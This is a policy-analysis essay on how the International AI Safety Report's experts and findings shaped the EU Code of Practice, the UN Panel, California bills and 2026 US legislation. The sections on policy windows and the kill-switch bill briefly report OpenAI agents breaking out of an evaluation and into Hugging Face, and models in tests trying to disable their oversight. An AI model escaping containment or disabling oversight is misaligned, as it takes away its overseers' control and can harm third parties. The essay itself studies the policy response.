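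## How much influence runs through the experts themselves?

The UN Panel cited the Report when it adopted the phrase "evidence dilemma", but it could have learned the phrase from Bengio, its co-chair, without reading the Report. The same problem arises with the EU's Code and California's working group, because people who had worked on the Report also worked on those policy efforts. Their knowledge could have shaped the resulting policy even if nobody had read the Report.

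The political scientist Peter Haas described this kind of influence in a 1992 article on epistemic communities. These are networks of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it, which values are at stake, and what sort of policy would help. Governments facing an unfamiliar problem ask such experts for advice. The experts then sit on committees, join delegations or take jobs in ministries, and bring their beliefs with them.

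If the Report influences policy mainly through its text, any government could use it from the day of publication, since it is free online, and would get only what the text contains. If the influence runs mainly through the experts, ideas should enter policy mainly where those experts hold positions. The ideas might arrive before publication, and nobody would need to cite anything. Experts could also pass on opinions that they had kept out of the Report. Their influence should fade after they leave those positions, even though the Report stays online.

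### Who worked on both the Report and the EU's Code?

The EU's AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to draft the Code in four working groups. All 13 signed the opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Five of them also have named roles in the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*.

| Working group | Chairs and vice-chairs with a named role in the Report | Other chairs and vice-chairs |
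|---|---|---|
| 1, transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (Spain's nominee to the advisory panel), Rishi Bommasani (writer) | Alexander Peukert, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2, risk assessment | None | Matthias Samwald, Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3, technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (chair), Daniel Privitera (lead writer) | Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4, governance | Marietje Schaake (senior adviser) | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

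Rajkumar and Anderljung have weaker ties to the Report. Its secretariat thanked Rajkumar in 2025 for support or comments, and Anderljung was one of dozens of informal reviewers of the 2026 edition, which came out after the Code.

The other five had the same roles in the interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, four months before the EU appointed them in September 2024. Writing on the full edition ended on 5 December, so they could have been working on both texts for about nine weeks. The five are a small share of the 96 experts who worked on that edition, but they include its chair and its lead writer.

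The influence of these experts depends partly on which working groups they joined. The second group was responsible for identifying and assessing risks, and none of its leaders had a named role in the Report. Yet the list of risks is the part of the Code that an assessment could most plausibly have shaped. In its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), the European AI Office also asked the group to work from the Office's own proposal. The Report's ideas could have reached that proposal through Juha Heikkilä, one of the Office's advisers and the EU's nominee to the Report's advisory panel, but sitting on the panel doesn't mean he contributed to the proposal.

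The drafters referred to the interim Report most clearly in their second draft, in the part about choosing risks. That looks like influence through the document, since the people leading that work would have had to look the Report up. Bengio and Privitera's group dealt with safeguards, and two of the Code's late additions were safeguards, one on AI agents and one on making a model's reasoning transparent. This fits Haas's account a little better, though new products would also explain both additions. The four groups worked closely together, so outsiders can't tell who wrote which sentence.

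The Report makes no recommendations, but some of its contributors made several to the Commission. When the Code came out, the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for its safety chapter published a statement, which the Future of Life Institute hosts. They urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200, to recruit as the British institute does, with higher pay than governments usually offer, and to open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. The nine included Privitera, Schaake and Bengio, who chairs the Report. The other six had no formal role in the Report but made the same recommendations, so these three may well have held the same views without it.

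### The UN Panel, national advisers and safety institutes

The overlap with the UN Panel is smaller. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists 40 people, five of whom have also worked on the Report. The five are Bengio; Hoda Heidari, who helped write the first two versions; Teresa Ludermir, a senior adviser since 2024; Bernhard Schölkopf, a senior adviser to both full editions; and Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the advisory panel. Bengio is the only person with a named role in the Report, the Code and the UN Panel. He also belongs to the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, a separate body, according to his website.

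Institutions also link the two assessments. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, sat on the Report's advisory panel. Mila, which provides part of the Report's secretariat, says several members of its community contributed to the UN Panel's preliminary report. Australia's UN Panel member, Qinghua Lu, works at CSIRO, the national science agency. Liming Zhu also works there, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources names him as Australia's representative on the advisory panel for the Report's 2026 edition.

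Several of these experts also advise their own governments. On the UN Panel, Yutaka Matsuo chairs the Japanese cabinet office's expert committee on AI strategy, Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, and Joëlle Barral was a member of France's commission on generative AI. On the Report's advisory panel, Oleksii Molchanovskyi chairs Ukraine's expert committee on AI, and Mona Nemer is Canada's chief science adviser.

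The *International AI Safety Report*'s advisory panel had 31 members in July 2025, and about half of them worked for a national government or a state agency. According to the Report's membership page, members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", so the organisers planned for some of the Report's influence to come through the panel members themselves.

The Report's contributor lists record only one writer or senior adviser leaving for a safety institute. Paul Christiano advised on the interim version before joining the American institute. The bigger link is administrative. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues name nine members of the secretariat at the British institute.

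People have also moved from policy to the assessment. Scott Singer was one of the main authors of California's report on frontier AI and then joined the writing group for the Report's 2026 edition. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's working group, informally reviewed that edition. Bommasani wrote for all three versions of the Report, was a main author of California's report, and helped lead the EU group on transparency. California's experts and the EU's drafters both wanted AI companies to disclose more, but these endorsements are not fully independent because Bommasani worked with both groups.

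All these counts are minimums, because people often advise ministries without appearing on a public list.

Having an expert in the right country has not been enough to get an assessment used. When France hosted the Paris summit, its nominee to the Report's advisory panel, Guillaume Avrin, worked in the government's AI coordination office, yet the summit statement did not mention the Report. Ravindran joined the UN Panel in the same month as the New Delhi summit, whose declaration mentions neither assessment. India is a weak test of Haas's prediction, because an academic like Ravindran may have had no access to the people drafting the declaration. France is a better test, and the result there counts against the prediction.

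### Do international organisations favour a small group of scientists?

In *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) measured how much policy relies on the same few scientists. They analysed 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations, such as the World Health Organization and the World Bank, had cited in policy documents from 2015 to 2023. Only 0.71% of all papers published since 2015 had been cited in this way.

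The researchers sorted the cited papers into 23 fields, split the credit for each paper equally among its authors, and ranked the scientists in each field by their total credit. They then counted down each ranking until they had accounted for 30% of the field's policy-cited papers, and called the scientists they had counted "policy-influential scientists". In climate modelling, this took 258 people, or 0.62% of the scientists with a cited paper. In data science and AI it took 3.5%, more than five times the share in climate modelling.

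The leading climate modellers also formed one dense cluster of co-authors, while the leading scientists in data science and AI had no clear core. This is some evidence that no single tight network dominates scientific advice on AI. But the data end in 2023, before the first version of the Report, and the field includes much more than AI safety. Citations would also miss people who influence policy by chairing a drafting group.

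Asatani and colleagues then asked whether organisations cited the influential climate scientists because of their subjects or their standing. They used software to match each of these scientists' papers with papers by others that had very similar abstracts, came out within a year of it and shared no authors with it. Across 2,450 pairs, policy documents cited 50.1% of the influential scientists' papers and 28.1% of the others. The researchers suggest that close relationships with policymakers may explain the gap.

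The comparison is partly circular, because scientists qualify as influential by having papers that policy documents cite. Suppose that 1,000 scientists each write two papers alone, and that a lottery gives every paper a 30% chance of being cited. On average, 90 scientists will have both papers cited, 420 will have one cited, and 490 will have none, for a total of 600 cited papers. The 90 scientists with both papers cited wrote 180 of the 600, or 30%, so they are the influential scientists by the study's definition. Policy documents cited all of their papers and only 23% of everyone else's, even though every paper had the same chance of being cited.

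Real scientists write many more papers than this, so luck matters less. Still, some of the gap between 50.1% and 28.1% almost certainly comes from the definition, and the published figures don't show how much. A fairer test would identify the influential scientists from citations up to a given year, such as 2019, and compare only papers they published afterwards.

The gap could also have other causes. Of the 258 influential climate scientists, 97 had written for the IPCC. This study counts IPCC reports as policy documents, so an IPCC author who cites their own paper in a chapter gives it a policy citation. Two papers with similar abstracts can also differ in how useful they are. The influential group worked more on climate scenarios and model comparisons, which international organisations need for planning.

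Another of the study's results mostly avoids the circularity because it relies on authors' earlier records. A paper's chance of a policy citation rose above 10% if any of its authors already had at least eight policy-cited papers. Including this information also improved predictions that already accounted for the journal and the paper's references. Good scientists who keep working on relevant subjects would produce some of this pattern without favouritism, but people who have influenced policy once do seem likely to do so again.

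Something similar may have happened with the Code. The AI Office looked for chairs with experience of work such as "synthesising submissions and comments by a variety of stakeholders", which fairly describes writing the Report. The Report may therefore have influenced the Code by making the Report's contributors look like obvious candidates. Bengio was famous enough not to need the credential, but it may have helped others.

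### One source or several?

Dual roles can be a sensible use of scarce expertise. The Code's chairs had about nine months and no pay, and few people know the research on AI risks well enough to turn it into rules. Someone who has just spent a year reviewing that research can answer questions in a meeting that an official would otherwise have to look up. Well-known chairs may also make the Code more credible. An August 2024 commentary (Euronews, 2024) argued that appointing internationally renowned experts would give it legitimacy and make it easier for companies outside the EU to accept.

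The less favourable reading is that a narrow group's views end up looking like several independent sources. In the second draft of the Code, for example, the drafters considered whether major international documents recognised a risk, and listed the interim Report and an interim report by a UN advisory body as separate examples of such documents. Schaake had advised on the interim Report, was a member of the UN body, and was helping to lead the drafting of the Code. The drafters also cited the G7 and the OECD, so the test did not rely only on documents she was connected to, but its sources were less independent than they looked.

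The same problem affects anyone who cites the Report and the UN Panel together. If the Panel agrees with the Report about loss of control, that would be weaker confirmation than agreement from experts with no ties to the Report. It would still be some confirmation, because 35 of the Panel's 40 members had no named role in the Report and could have objected. Asatani and colleagues see a similar trade-off in science advice generally. Tight networks of experts can give clear advice quickly, but they risk holding on to one way of thinking and leaving out researchers from poorer countries.

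Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires shared beliefs about causes, and the Report's contributors as a whole don't meet it. They wrote in the January 2025 edition that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The contributors to that edition and the next include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue elsewhere that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. A smaller group around Bengio may come closer to meeting the definition.

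That smaller group would have power out of proportion to its size. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair chooses the writers and makes the final decision on scope and wording. Advisory panel members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim version has a section for differing views, but neither full edition lists one in its table of contents.

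On this evidence, experts' dual roles probably accounted for more of the Report's influence in California and in the drafting of the EU's Code than at the summits.

### What the conflict-of-interest rules cover

The EU had the strictest written rules. The AI Office required chairs to have no financial or other interest that could affect their independence, and to declare any direct or indirect interests. It said it might publish the declarations. The Report's own rules are looser. Its editions should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing". Members of the UN Panel serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

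Before the Commission announced the EU appointments, three members of the European Parliament from different political groups, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, asked for clarity about the selection process (Euronews, 2024). Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*, added that a change of leadership at the Commission might have disrupted the process. The press accounts don't mention anyone's work on the Report.

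At the UN, Ukraine supported the Panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving the expert Russia nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Panel's Russian member, Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, a large Russian bank. Other members work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose products are among those the Panel assesses.

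Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University (2026), whose Tech Policy Press article questioned how the Panel chose its topics, also argue more broadly that the Panel has not made clear how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Without that, they say, it is hard to tell the Panel apart from the many interest groups in AI governance. The UN's general answer, in its FAQ, is that members disclose their interests, that the secretariat doesn't direct their scientific work, and that the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. These are real protections, but disclosure to the UN only helps outsiders if they can see it, and the UN doesn't promise in the FAQ to publish the disclosures.

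Bengio's position is harder to classify. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops technical approaches to AI safety. According to Fortune (2026), its backers include the Gates Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and Cuéllar sits on its board. A critic could say that leading LawZero gives Bengio a reason to find that AI is dangerous and that technical research can help, though one could reply that he founded it because he already believed both. His post there is also on public record, in both the Report's 2026 edition and the UN's list of members. Conflict-of-interest rules do little about sincere convictions, because they are meant to deal with money and divided loyalties.

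Bengio tries to keep his roles apart. When he argued for an international agreement on AI in the Transformer interview, he was speaking as a researcher, not as the Report's chair. The distinction is fair, but a minister who hears the argument may remember that it came from Bengio without remembering which role he was speaking in.

Official replies to these concerns mostly address independence from companies and governments. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the drafters as 13 independent experts who had input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Report's writers stress that they had full discretion over its content. Both statements can be true even if the Report and the Code are not independent of each other.

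The Report's contributor lists don't help readers notice this. They note that Christiano left for a safety institute and that another adviser, Pascale Fung, left for Meta. But the 2026 edition lists Bengio, Privitera, Bommasani and Schaake without mentioning that they had helped to draft the EU's Code, a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they meet the EU's requirements. Their role is relevant because the edition has a section on risk management practices and notes that a few jurisdictions are starting to make some of these practices legally binding. A line in the contributor list would have been enough to disclose it.

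## How do opposing sides use the same assessment?

Contributors to the Report have disagreed publicly about AI regulation. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, and Rishi Bommasani both contributed to the January 2025 edition. A few weeks after it came out, Casper and two colleagues criticised an article led by Bommasani that called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching rules. Both sides could quote the Report in support because it recorded experts' disagreements without settling them.

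### Why one finding supports opposite policies

The Report "does not endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach", as Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) write in one of its Key Updates. To turn a finding about risk into a policy, a minister also has to judge what a rule would cost, how well it would work, and how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose two ministers read the same evidence, and both conclude that there is a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that would cost £50 billion. Both also think that a testing rule would halve this chance, which would prevent £250 million of expected damage a year. One minister thinks the rule would cost £100 million a year and supports it. The other thinks it would cost £400 million, mostly in lost investment, and opposes it. Either could cite the 1% figure in a speech without misusing the evidence.

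Disagreement among experts gives each side even more to choose from. In the 2025 edition, estimates of when the less certain harms might arrive ranged from a few years to decades. A supporter of regulation can accurately quote the low end, and an opponent can accurately quote the high end.

### Fair selection, quotation out of context and silence

Anyone who quotes a long report has to choose which parts to use. The selection is fair if the quoter's point still holds when a reader sees the surrounding text. A quotation is out of context if the words are accurate but the original writer was making a different point. People can also leave out an assessment entirely, even when it bears directly on their argument.

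The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the evidence dilemma fairly, including both its warning against acting too early and its warning against waiting. No opponent of the bill appears to have quoted the warning against acting too early in reply.

Quotations taken out of context are easier to find in arguments about evidence than in citations of the Report. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) printed three anonymous quotations and invited readers to guess which came from the AI debate and which from old debates about tobacco and climate change. One came from a letter that Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom opposing SB 1047, the California bill he later vetoed. In the quotation, which has the topic blanked out, they concede that certain risks might "justify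 this precaution" and add, "But current evidence suggests otherwise."

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had used nearly the same words eight days earlier in a letter to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. In the letter, she was discussing only open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, and she cited a federal report that advised monitoring such models rather than restricting them. The quiz had to hide the topic to work, so readers would probably think she was dismissing AI risks in general. That impression isn't far wrong, since she did call some of the bill's concerns hypothetical, but her sentence supports a narrower claim than it seems to in the quiz.

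The most common of the three patterns is that neither side mentions the assessment. Lofgren wrote to Wiener in August 2024, less than three months after the interim Report came out, and Wiener replied within days, but neither mentioned the Report. Lofgren could have cited its finding that experts disagreed about loss of control, and Wiener its sections on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Wiener instead cited company documents, press reports and a former US national security adviser. He even cited the promises that AI companies had made at the Seoul summit, the meeting for which experts had prepared the interim Report.

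The House of Lords debate of January 2026 was similar. According to Hansard, Lord Fairfax of Cameron said that the head of Anthropic put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, who was more sceptical, said that many experts saw "a great deal of hype" around human-level AI. Listeners could not tell how many experts held either view, and the Report's account of how experts disagree could have helped them.

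### The same source on both sides

There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of legislators on opposite sides of an AI bill quoting the same passage of the Report. They have done this with other sources, which gives some idea of what would happen if the Report became more prominent.

Lofgren and Wiener both cited NIST, the US standards agency, in their disagreement over California's SB 1047. Lofgren objected that the bill would make companies follow NIST guidance that "does not yet exist". Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) answered that NIST had just issued a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models. Both were right, because the draft was not yet final. They disagreed about whether a legislature should rely on unfinished standards. Wiener thought legislators would never pass anything if they waited for complete clarity.

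People have also used Newsom's message vetoing the bill in opposite ways. Casper and colleagues quote his demand for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" as an example of politicians wanting to wait. The Assembly's analysts quote him saying that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and present SB 53 as the kind of law he had asked for. Both quotations are accurate, but the analysts gave a fuller picture of his position because they also included his objection to the earlier bill. Both sets of writers favour regulation, but Casper and colleagues were using Newsom as an example of opposition, while the analysts were writing about a bill that needed his signature.

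The working group that Newsom convened after the veto received praise for different reasons. CDT (2025), the digital rights group, called the working group's March draft "admirably evidence-focused" and welcomed that it did not build on "speculative or purely theoretical concerns". Three months later, a California Senate press release quoted the final version's evidence on chemical and biological dangers in support of Wiener's bill. These uses are compatible, partly because the working group added newer evidence on dangerous capabilities after the March draft. Someone who treated the two versions as one could wrongly accuse either side of cherry-picking.

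British peers drew opposite lessons from one AI model. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners and to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested it. In a June 2026 debate, according to a Westminster Brief transcript, a supporter of binding rules warned that a future developer might be "more blindly profit-driven". An opponent of new rules later said the limited release showed that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. One company's decision about one model is weak evidence for either claim. Nobody mentioned the Report in the part of the debate that covers both arguments, though the Report reviews what many companies do to manage risk.

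Casper and Bommasani come closest to being a pair who both use the Report itself. Casper and colleagues quote the interim version on how hard it is to study AI's effects on society, and argue that policymakers who insist on evidence will neglect whatever is hard to measure. Bommasani and his co-authors later used the January 2025 edition to separate risks that already cause harm from those with only partial evidence, and took the experts' disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. Both uses are fair, but both groups took only a description of the evidence from the Report and drew the policy conclusions themselves.

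### Should rules wait for evidence of harm?

Most of these quotations belong to an argument about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. The case for waiting has roughly four premises:

1. Rules are costly, and governments find them hard to undo.
2. There is little evidence that advanced AI causes the most severe harms.
3. Better evidence will arrive with time.
4. Existing laws can deal with most problems until it does.

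In comments to the White House's science office, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) made the economic case for "strategic forbearance", which means applying existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while gathering evidence. ICLE argued that this preserves "option value", because a government that waits can still adopt a rule later, while one that adopts a bad rule now may be stuck with it.

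The argument from option value depends on what else is irreversible. If a government can repeal a reporting rule but nobody can undo a release of dangerous model weights, acting early keeps more options open. Waiting also has no option value if the government won't know more next year than it does now.

#### Is there too little evidence?

People who want rules to follow the evidence don't agree on what the evidence shows, so a standard of demonstrated harm doesn't determine which rules a government should adopt. Lofgren supported acting on "demonstrable risks to public safety" and wrote that there was ample evidence of discrimination by AI. Jacob Helberg of Stanford University, whom Casper and colleagues quote as part of the same broad camp, called rules on AI discrimination a solution to "a problem that really doesn't exist".

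The absence of past disasters is poor evidence that a rare disaster won't happen, especially if the technology keeps changing. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. If each launch had a 7% chance of disaster and the launches were independent, nine in a row would still succeed about half the time.

This doesn't show that AI will cause a disaster, since most technologies with a clean record don't. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the Report, argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because there is no past data to check them against. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz similarly argues that governments should first establish the marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. This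 is a reasonable request, but measuring marginal risk requires access to the models and information about how people use them.

#### Will better evidence arrive by itself?

Casper and colleagues make their best arguments about companies, which hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that if an engineer describes a possible defect in an email, an opposing lawyer could use that email in court.

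They also argue that the research itself is biased. Harms that are easy to test get more attention, and researchers are unrepresentative of the people AI affects. Many work for technology companies or receive funding from them. These biases are real, but they don't all skew findings in the same direction. A researcher who studies catastrophic risks has reasons to find them, and a company may exaggerate how powerful its models are.

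The comparison with tobacco is weaker. Tobacco companies did call for more research to delay regulation, but that shows only that people can abuse the argument. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote Bommasani's 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, didn't disclose their industry ties. Readers deserved to know about those ties, but they don't make the article's reasoning wrong.

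#### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues address the problem by separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information.

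They list 15 such measures, including registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place and the UK had only one, its AI Security Institute.

They also answer two objections. The first is that the measures would be too burdensome, and they reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of this. The second is that process rules would lead to stricter ones, and they reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

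The second reply is better than the first. Registering a model is cheap, but several other measures on the list, such as having an independent party assess each advanced system, cost more. A promise by OpenAI or Google DeepMind to assess risks is also weak evidence of what a smaller company could afford. And a badly designed reporting rule could produce thousands of pages that nobody reads, adding costs but little evidence.

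By July 2025, Bommasani's group had moved closer to this position. Its seventeen members and three new co-authors recommended that governments encourage pre-release testing, require large companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers from legal action. They also proposed agreeing in advance which evidence should trigger which response. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear could still agree on what to do if it does. This time they disclosed several of their ties to companies.

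The two groups now mostly agree about process rules, but they may still disagree about how much evidence bans or compulsory safeguards should require. Casper and colleagues say only that weak evidence "can be" a legitimate reason to delay such measures, while the 2024 article called for a high standard of evidence for any "highly committal policy".

Californian legislators moved in the same direction, from SB 1047, which would have barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models, to SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, still opposed SB 53 in July 2025, though the change should have satisfied critics whose only objection was a lack of evidence. For some opponents, the cost of any rule probably mattered more than the evidence.

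The incidents of 2026 did not settle the argument either. *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* (White, 2026) describes a Washington conference held in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the idea that AI would make humanity extinct a "hoax". Representative Greg Casar wanted to pause the most advanced AI development. None of the speakers White quotes cited an assessment.

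### Do political parties cite the same science?

Evidence from other policy areas suggests that opponents rarely use the same research. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) uses the Overton policy database to examine documents from 1995 to 2021, including 49,345 from US congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. These documents contain 424,199 references to scientific papers.

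Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as right-leaning ones. When control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, the committee made an average of 196 more citations to science in the next two-year Congress. This last comparison is more convincing because it follows the same committees over time, which rules out the possibility that Democrats simply ran the committees that deal with scientific subjects.

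The parties also cited mostly different papers. Only 5% to 6% appeared in documents from both sides. That figure exaggerates the divide, because a paper cited only once can't have been cited by both. So the researchers looked at papers with at least two citations and estimated how many both sides would have cited if party made no difference.

| Papers with at least two policy citations | Cited by both sides | Expected if party made no difference |
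|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | 31.1% | 58.7% |
| Think tanks | 20.5% | 50.6% |

Different priorities explain only part of the gap, since it remained when the researchers matched documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair about the minimum wage, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank together cited 62 papers, but only one appeared in both documents. The left-leaning think tank cited research on who gains from a higher minimum wage, and the right-leaning one cited research on jobs.

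Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around US government. Among Democrats, 96% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7% of Republicans. Lower trust among Republicans may explain some of the difference in citations. Another possible explanation is that most American scientists are Democrats and may choose topics that interest Democratic politicians. The researchers note that it isn't possible to tell from citations alone whether research was used strategically or in some other way.

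#### What carries over to AI

The numbers probably don't apply to the Report, because the documents predate it and cover one country, and arguments about AI don't follow party lines as closely. Lofgren, Wiener and Newsom are all Democrats, so sorting documents by party would not have shown the dispute over SB 1047. White reports that in September 2026 the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a joint proposal on AI safety.

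Selective use of an assessment is also harder to see than selective use of individual papers. When each side picks its own papers, the references show the selection, but both sides can cite the Report while relying on different passages, and a citation count will show only that they share a source.

People who disagree about a policy often care about different effects of it, and look for research on the effects they care about. The Report is mainly about AI's risks, and has much less on compliance costs or competition with China. This may be why opponents of regulation seldom quote it, even though many of the uncertainties it describes would support their case. If so, evidence on the costs and benefits of particular rules might lead them to use it, but a more even-handed account of the risks would not.

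### Is strategic citation a failure?

Strategic citation is clearly a failure when it misleads people about what an assessment found. But a fair quotation, even a strategic one, may do some good because it commits the person quoting to a source that opponents can check.

Neither Lofgren nor Wiener changed position in their exchange, but by arguing about whether NIST's guidance was ready, both implicitly accepted that it was relevant to the bill. A final version would have weakened one of Lofgren's objections. It could also have weakened Wiener's case, if NIST had concluded that nobody could yet test for the dangers the bill covered. Arguments about company press releases or the opinions of famous scientists can't be resolved in a comparable way.

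Shared sources may also help the people who cite them. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that think tank documents citing papers used by both sides received 36.9% more policy citations than documents citing only one side's science. The difference was 65% for right-leaning think tanks and 25.6% for left-leaning ones. These are correlations, which could arise because think tanks that read widely also write better reports. Furnas and Wang also found that both sides shared papers in computer science at only 20% to 25% of the expected rate, one of the lowest of any field. Policymakers who work on AI may therefore have few shared sources, which would make a source that both sides accept more valuable.

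Citing a source commits people to it only weakly, because they can stop citing it when it no longer suits them. The civil society groups that cited the Report to get discrimination back into the EU's Code would find less support in the 2026 edition, which dropped bias as a topic. Someone who wants a narrower Code could now cite that edition against them. The groups would have to explain that the writers dropped the topic partly to complement the UN's work and had not decided that it was unimportant, or they could cite a different source.

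## What else moved AI policy in the same years?

Most people who argued about AI policy in Washington in 2026 talked about AI agents that had broken out of tests, a researcher who had resigned in alarm, and opinion polls, without citing any assessment. If those are enough to explain why Congress took up AI safety that year, there is little reason to credit the assessments. This can be checked, because members of Congress and campaigners usually gave reasons for the several bills, letters and press releases they put out between July and November.

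### Where laws come from after a disaster

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that governments act when three things that usually develop separately coincide: people see a problem, somebody has a workable idea, and the politics are favourable. He called such a moment a policy window. Windows close quickly, so legislators seldom have time to invent a response. They mostly adopt an idea that has circulated for years, which its supporters present as the answer to recent events.

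A focusing event can open a policy window. Thomas Birkland, who studied how Congress responds to disasters, defined focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or show that harm is possible, and that politicians and the public learn about at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill is a standard example. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s without passing a comprehensive law, but it passed one less than a year and a half after the tanker ran aground in Alaska in 1989.

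Assessments can still have influence under this theory. Kingdon thought a single event rarely gets a subject onto the agenda unless it confirms something people already half believed. The Report could have supplied that belief, so that when AI agents broke into a company, members of Congress saw a loss of control and not just another hack. It could also have supplied some of the ideas they then adopted.

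### July: a bill older than its stated reason

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had caused the break-in at Hugging Face, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

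In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors cited the break-in, a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, and an earlier dispute over two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Neither the sponsors nor the five supporters they quoted named an assessment. The supporter from the Future of Life Institute came closest, mentioning controlled tests in which models tried to disable their own oversight. The Report reviews such research, but the supporter gave no source.

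The break-in probably wasn't why Lieu and Moran wrote the bill. The printed text has a drafting stamp dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were under evaluation when they broke out. A court might decide that the exclusion stops applying once an agent escapes, but someone writing the bill in response to the break-in would probably have said whether it does.

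The June dispute is a better candidate, because the government had stretched an export law to do something that the bill would let it do directly. But most of the bill's content seems to come from California. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, also contained a kill switch, and it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train at cloud-computing prices. Lieu and Moran use the same threshold. Their bill also covers only companies with at least $500 million in revenue and requires incident reports within 15 days, and both numbers appear in SB 53. It is unlikely that all four matches are coincidences.

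Lieu and Moran already had a remedy from 2024, and the July break-in gave them a much better argument for it. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) opens its case for a kill switch with the break-in. Politicians can use an incident strategically, just as they can use an assessment. A press release citing an incident no more proves that the incident caused a bill than a footnote citing the Report proves that the Report did.

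### August and September: warnings from inside the companies

In August, George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a bill that would have CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models, track how far AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. His office's announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says the bill responds "directly" to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

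Whitesides and Harrigan were willing to name a document they thought would help their case, so the Report's absence from similar press releases is stronger evidence against its influence than its absence from a statute would be.

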